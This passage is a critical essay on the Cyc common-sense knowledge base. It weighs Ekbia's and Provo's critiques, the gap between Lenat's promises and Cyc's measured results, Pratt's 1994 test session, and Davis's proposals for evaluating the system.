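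The best argument for a limit in principle is a regress, and Lenat's paper contains a good example. The umbrella rule needs an exception for people who can't use their arms. That exception depends on there being no magic, so it needs its own exception in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, where an umbrella might carry itself. The second exception will have assumptions too. Lenat conceded that nobody can ever state all such assumptions and that the general problem is "arbitrarily hard". He proposed to settle for the dozen dimensions that gave the most benefit for the least effort, and to have Cyc treat nothing as exceptional without a specific reason. That default stops the regress in practice, but the engine still has to find the reason when there is one, which is the relevance problem again.

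No finite set of assertions and context labels can therefore guarantee that a program will always find the relevant facts. People also overlook relevant facts every day. A system's usefulness depends on how often and how badly it fails, which has to be measured.

### Wikidata, Schema.org and gelato

Ekbia writes on p. 128, in the passage Provo quotes, that any result about Cyc "may apply to all systems that fall into this category". His reasons are that such systems share the logicist framework (the attempt to get intelligence from statements in formal logic), are limited to explicit knowledge, and are incapable of dealing with meaning that depends on context and use. "Incapable" is hard to reconcile with his praise of contexts four pages earlier, unless he meant that people have to describe each context beforehand.

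Provo tests the claim on the Semantic Web, an effort to publish facts online in a form that programs can process. Ramanathan Guha, who did most of the work on Cyc's first context mechanism, left Cyc in the mid-1990s and helped create RDF, the Semantic Web's basic format. Each RDF statement has a subject, a predicate and an object. Guha later created Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling what web pages describe. Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone can edit, uses statements similar in form to RDF's.

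Ekbia's generalisation holds only partly for Wikidata. Search is not slow in the same way, because Wikidata's simple statements are much easier to process than statements in CycL. Lenat and Marcus point out that such systems give up expressiveness to gain speed. Choosing the right context is still a problem, because Wikidata can store conflicting claims about the same thing, each with its own sources and qualifications, such as dates. Provo asks how a program should choose which claim to use, and she sees a danger of an infinite regress of rules here too.

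Her example of gelato shows the problem on a small scale. Wikidata gives each concept a single entry with labels in many languages. The entry labeled "ice cream" in English is labeled "gelato" in Italian. A separate entry is labeled "gelato" in English and "gelato italiano" in Italian, and its Italian description specifies the percentages of milk fat and air. The word "gelato" therefore refers to the general concept in Italian and to a particular kind of dessert in English.

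Provo uses the case to show that some concepts are specific to a culture. The case also counts against a strict reading of Ekbia, because the editors recorded the difference in a formal system once they had noticed it. But a program can't tell from the two entries alone which dessert a customer has in mind when she asks for gelato in an Italian café in London. It also needs to know something about the customer and the café.

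Wikidata and Schema.org can mostly leave people to choose which claims apply. When someone searches for an ambiguous term, a search engine can show several short summaries, and the reader picks the right one. Smith proposed something similar for Cyc in 1991. He suggested keeping the English articles that Lenat's staff worked from and using the formal statements as an index to them, without claiming that the system was intelligent. Provo thinks the Semantic Web has largely become what Smith described, and that much of the criticism of Cyc doesn't apply to it because its aims are modest. But this depends on a person reading the result, and other programs, including AI systems, now take facts from Wikidata automatically and have to select the relevant claims without a person's help.

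## Cyc's promises compared with its results

Smith's suggestion that Cyc serve as an index, with no claim to intelligence, does well by the standard in Ekbia's prologue. Ekbia judges an AI project's importance less by its size or sophistication than by whether its makers' claims match what it does and signifies. In his view, a system with trivial ambitions can be more promising than a grand project with hidden gaps between what its makers claim and what it does. He doesn't count bugs against a project, because all technical work has them, but he does care whether the builders respond to a problem by re-examining the assumptions behind it or by looking for a quick fix.

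Cyc does fairly well on that last point. Lenat's team replaced slots with logic and one flat world with contexts. They also gave up the search for a single method of reasoning and used more than a thousand specialised modules instead. But they still assumed that people had to enter a large amount of common sense by hand before a program could learn the rest.

### Building, explaining and talking

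Ekbia traces the gaps between what AI researchers claim and what they achieve to their pursuit of three practices at once. They build working systems, try to explain the human mind, and describe their systems in psychological terms. The psychological descriptions are supposed to connect the engineering with the explanation of the mind. Ekbia thinks they widen the distance between the two, because a system can work well without explaining anything about people, and words such as "know" and "learn" make this easy to overlook.

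Cyc's makers described it in different ways. Whitten (1996) reports in *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*, last updated in September 1995, that the team preferred to call it an engineering effort, not a theoretical one. The FAQ adds that a robot linked to Cyc would not have a sense of self as a human does. Cyc had predicates that referred to the symbol "Cyc", but no representation of itself in space. Six years later, Lenat told the Los Angeles Times that Cyc had goals and "an awareness of itself", as Hiltzik (2001) reports in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*. The system may have changed in between, and Lenat added that it didn't "care" about things as people do. Still, few newspaper readers would have guessed that self-awareness might mean only that some assertions included a symbol for Cyc. Provo notes that in 2013 Guha described Cyc as a project whose product was expected to "wake up".

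Such language encourages the Eliza effect, people's readiness to see more understanding in a program than it has, named after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Ekbia calls its counterpart the Attribution Fallacy, in which people uncritically accept the suggestion that a program deals with real-world situations. Readers who hear that a program explained a failed shuttle launch, for example, tend to assume that it has a picture of the launch roughly like their own. Ekbia mostly blames researchers, who seldom warn readers how tiny the program's world is, though he grants that the researchers partly fall for the effect themselves.

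An illustration, which is neither Ekbia's nor actual CycL, shows how much the English names contribute. These are the three lines that put Bush's foot in Washington, with arbitrary symbols in place of the names:

- R1(K1, K2)
- R2(K3, K1)
- For all x, y and z: if R2(x, y) and R1(y, z), then R1(x, z)

The engine derives R1(K3, K2), just as it derived the location of the foot. But nobody could tell from these lines that they concern a president, since they would be equally true of a page, a book and a library. The program still has the pattern of the inference, but the reader supplied the meanings of "foot" and "city".

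The idea behind the illustration goes back to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, whom Ekbia cites. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), he criticised programmers for crediting programs with abilities by giving their parts names such as UNDERSTAND. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine.

A defender of Cyc could reply that replacing the English names takes nothing away from the engine, which never used them, and that the important thing is how many other assertions mention each symbol. In a large knowledge base, K3 would also be linked to the symbols for toes, shoes and walking, so it could no longer stand for a page in a book.

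Yuret (1996), in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, a review of Cyc, similarly scrambled the English, using a toy program about animals. The program had rules about flying and laying eggs but couldn't answer where the eggs are before a bird lays them, a question any five-year-old can answer. Yuret said he was not arguing that symbols can never have meaning for a machine. His test of understanding was whether a program could answer such questions, and Cyc might pass where the toy program failed.

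Cyc's label "causal" implied more understanding than Cyc had. Copeland points out that it was only a tag, because Cyc contained no account of what people know when they know that one thing causes another. Guha nevertheless proposed using the tag to solve a well-known puzzle, in which an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive, so a program can't tell whether Freda died or the gun somehow became unloaded. Guha's method selects the explanation with the fewest changes not covered by a "causal" statement. Cyc had such a statement about people dying when shot with a loaded gun, so it could conclude that Freda was dead.

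Copeland noticed that this works only if Cyc hasn't been given the fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun. Once that fact is added, a "causal" statement covers either change, and the method provides no way to choose between them. A person who learned the same fact would have no trouble, since nobody in the story removed bullets. Someone who saw only the correct answer could easily commit the Attribution Fallacy and assume that Cyc had followed the story.

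### The schedule

The publisher's summary of Ekbia's chapter gives the deadlines for the three stages and the planned size and cost of the first stage. In the table, the 1995 results come from Whitten and the 2002 results from Stanford Magazine. The latest totals come from Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical essay based on archival research.

| | Promised | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | About 1 million by 1994 | About 400,000 in 1995, 1.5 million in 2002, about 30 million by 2025 |
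| Cost | $50 million | $60 million by 2002, about $200 million by 2025 |
| Labour | 200 person-years in the first decade | 600 person-years by 2002, about 2,000 by 2025 |
| Learning mainly by reading | Late 1990s | Not reached |
| Learning by discovery | From about 2001 | Not reached |

Cyc had passed a million assertions by 2001, but the change that was supposed to follow had not happened. The count is imprecise because the staff sometimes replaced many assertions with one general rule. The programmer Hal Finney wrote in a mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), that shortly before 1994 they had shrunk the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies. By the older way of counting, Cyc had probably passed a million assertions before the first deadline.

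Lenat could have answered that a million was too low an estimate. That answer became harder to defend in 2016, when he told MIT Technology Review about the "doneness of Cyc" and said that most of the knowledge left to add was in special fields such as finance or oncology. If the general knowledge was nearly complete, Cyc should have been able to pick up the specialised knowledge largely by reading. But Michael Stewart, who headed Lucid, the company then selling Cyc, said that his staff interviewed experts, went through a client's documents and put the results into Cyc. People built expert systems in much the same way, and Cyc was meant to speed up that slow process. Cyc may have made it faster, but Stewart gave no figures.

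In their 1990 book, Lenat and Guha openly put Cyc's chance of success at 50 to 60 per cent, as Copeland reports, so failure alone would not show that they had misled anyone. But in the same book Lenat forecast a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge" by the early 2000s, and the two hoped that by the turn of the century people would expect a new computer to come with Cyc. Ekbia counts undeliverable promises as hype, along with inflated descriptions of what a system already does. By 2001 Lenat was calling the hand-coding a "20-year detour", twice as long as the decade originally planned. Dreyfus later cited Cyc's repeatedly postponed goals as an example of the "first step fallacy", the assumption that early success will lead to more.

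### Pratt's session with Cyc

Ekbia had little independent evidence about what Cyc could do. Apart from a training course he took in 2002, he relied on a report by Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who questioned Cyc in 1994, according to Provo. *CYC: Building HAL* (2000), a student paper by Shawn Stoffer, quotes some of the long list of questions Pratt brought. One is how much taller Tom is than Harry, given how much taller Tom is than Dick and Dick is than Harry. Another is whether Tom can be taller than himself.

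Pratt never got to ask those questions. A Cyc engineer supervised the two-and-a-half-hour session, and Hiltzik reports that Cyc impressed Pratt by flagging inconsistencies between databases. But when he tried questions such as "Can people run?" and "How big is the Earth?", Cyc seemed to get stuck searching for relevant facts.

Finney, who summarised Pratt's report, lists other gaps. Cyc had an assertion that bread is food, but none that bread isn't a drink or that food isn't normally a drink. It contained the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It had assertions that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing connected hunger to starvation. That gap may explain Pratt's complaint to Stanford Magazine that Cyc included the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not "that you die without food".

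Critics who thought Cyc had done badly gave different reasons. Pratt told Hiltzik that it had no mechanism for finding specific facts, and he later told Stanford Magazine that researchers should work on machines' ability to reason instead of stuffing them with knowledge. Finney thought the knowledge was too patchy, since each answer seemed to depend on whether someone had entered the particular fact it needed. Hofstadter rejected Cyc's premise, telling the Los Angeles Times that intelligence is about making decisions with imperfect knowledge, not about having vast numbers of facts.

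The individual failures mostly support Pratt and Finney. Adding one assertion that nothing is both a food and a drink would fix the problem with bread, and a better search might have found whether people can run. Cycorp's programmers later told Pratt that they had fixed the search problem. The session is good evidence that in 1994 Cyc fell well short of what outsiders had been led to expect, and Pratt concluded that his expectations had been too high. It is much weaker evidence for Ekbia's view that written-out knowledge has limits. The session was also 14 years old when his book appeared.

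Ekbia got a more recent look at Cyc by attending a Cycorp course. Provo, citing one of Ekbia's notes, reports that the company aimed its courses at current or potential customers and that a place could take years to get. Ekbia learned more by attending than he would have by reading about Cyc, but a course for customers isn't an independent test.

### What secrecy hides

Ekbia writes that the drift from research to business "makes it difficult to judge Cyc on purely theoretical grounds" (p. 106, quoted by Provo). He adds that secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the project has met its goals. In 1995 only corporate sponsors could see the internal details, and Whitten asked others not to apply unless they could invest on a similar scale.

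Cycorp later released part of the system as OpenCyc, a free version planned to start with about 60,000 assertions. According to Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, OpenCyc had grown to about two million assertions by 2012, and researchers could license a version with five million. Cycorp has since discontinued both. OpenCyc consisted mostly of statements about what kind of thing something is, so it was a poor sample of the rules that were supposed to give Cyc common sense.

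The secrecy matters more for some of Ekbia's three practices than for others. A hospital can judge whether Cyc finds the right patients without seeing how it works. But if Cyc is supposed to show that hand-coded knowledge can produce common sense, other researchers have to be able to check the knowledge entered into it and the results it produced.

### Customers and the Pentagon test

Cyc did better as a business than its reputation among researchers would suggest. By 2002 it had contracts with the US Defense Department and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. In 2016 Lucid was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review, doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to give its chain of reasoning for each patient it chose. Davis, a computer scientist who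 studies common sense reasoning, concluded that customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had paid for it for 30 years. He added that this is hard to interpret without knowing how they used Cyc.

Cyc's best result in competition came in July 1998, when the Pentagon tested it alongside about a dozen other AI systems. Each team had to enter 300 pages of difficult data and then answer complicated strategic questions. Cyc scored better than all the others combined, according to Cycorp, and Hiltzik reports that the Pentagon made it the core of a new research programme. This result makes it hard to argue that Cyc was useless. But, as Finney pointed out, the test measured how well a team could enter and query a body of data, which Cyc's staff had been practising for years. It didn't measure common sense, so the result is consistent with what Pratt saw.

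Demonstrations are harder to interpret. In one for a Defense Department project, an engineer mentioned anthrax, and Cyc asked whether he meant the heavy metal band, the bacterium or the disease. When he asked whether the bacterium was toxic to people, Cyc ruled out People magazine. This is useful, and an expert system of the 1980s would probably have failed to do it. But the mechanism may be simple, since a rule that only living things can be poisoned would exclude the magazine. Davis found that most published examples of Cyc's reasoning similarly combined categories with restrictions on what can fill a place in a statement. He called their number "astonishingly small".

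### How to test Cyc

Davis also explained why nobody had settled the matter. Cyc has no single task, so it lacks the kind of obvious benchmark that a translation program has. Outsiders can't easily learn to use it, and a proper test needs its makers' cooperation. The share of true statements is the easiest thing to measure in a knowledge base, but nearly all of Cyc's statements are presumably true because people wrote them by hand. The important question is how much common sense the knowledge base covers, and nobody has a representative sample of common sense to compare it with.

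He proposed that Cycorp publish an overview of what Cyc contains, a large set of worked examples, and a detailed account of at least one field Cyc handles well. He also asked what had become of the 1985 paper's goal of encoding 400 sample encyclopedia articles and everything a reader needs to know to understand them. Under his proposal, four or five outside experts would then spend several months each, over about two years, testing Cyc on problems from several collections. For each failure, they would check whether Cyc lacked the necessary knowledge. If Cyc had it, they would check whether the engine's methods were too weak, the search took too long, or the engine preferred a wrong answer to the right one.

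These questions would have helped decide between Finney's explanation, which predicts that knowledge is missing, and Pratt's, which predicts that the knowledge is there but the engine can't find or use it. Davis would also have asked how much work it takes to add a missing fact without spoiling other answers, which bears on Ekbia's worry about relevance.

Davis reported that the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that researchers who needed everyday knowledge turned to almost anything else, including Wikipedia. But he did not take the lack of tests as proof that Cyc had failed, and he left open the possibility that researchers were neglecting a valuable resource. The missing tests still count somewhat against Cyc, because its makers had good reason to publish a convincing result. Finney thought it a bad sign that, as far as he could find, its makers had never invited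 Pratt or another outsider back to see how much Cyc had improved.

### Assessments since Lenat's death

In 2025, two years after Lenat's death, Liu judged that Cyc had failed to reach "intellectual maturity" and that there was still no evidence of general intelligence. He granted that Cycorp had achieved a financial stability unusual for a small technology company, but argued that all its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that firms such as Oracle and IBM also offered.

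One application that Stewart described is a partial exception, because it put everyday knowledge to commercial use. While looking for insider trading, the system found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and it applied the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. But a programmer could add that rule to an ordinary expert system in a few minutes, so the example doesn't show that Cyc's millions of other rules were worth their cost. To show that, Cyc would have to find many such connections that nobody had thought to program for the job.

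Cycorp continued to make large claims. Its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) lists three weaknesses of machine learning and presents Cyc as free of them: finding correlation instead of causation, needing a lot of training data and being unable to explain its results. The claim about explanation has good support, since Cyc can show each step of an inference. The claim about causation needs more evidence, since "causal" had once been only a tag.

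Some of Lenat's admirers have separated his goal from his product. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with him that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for language models, but he thought someone still had to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. Part of his case was that AI systems at the time lacked common sense, a claim that recent results from language models weaken.
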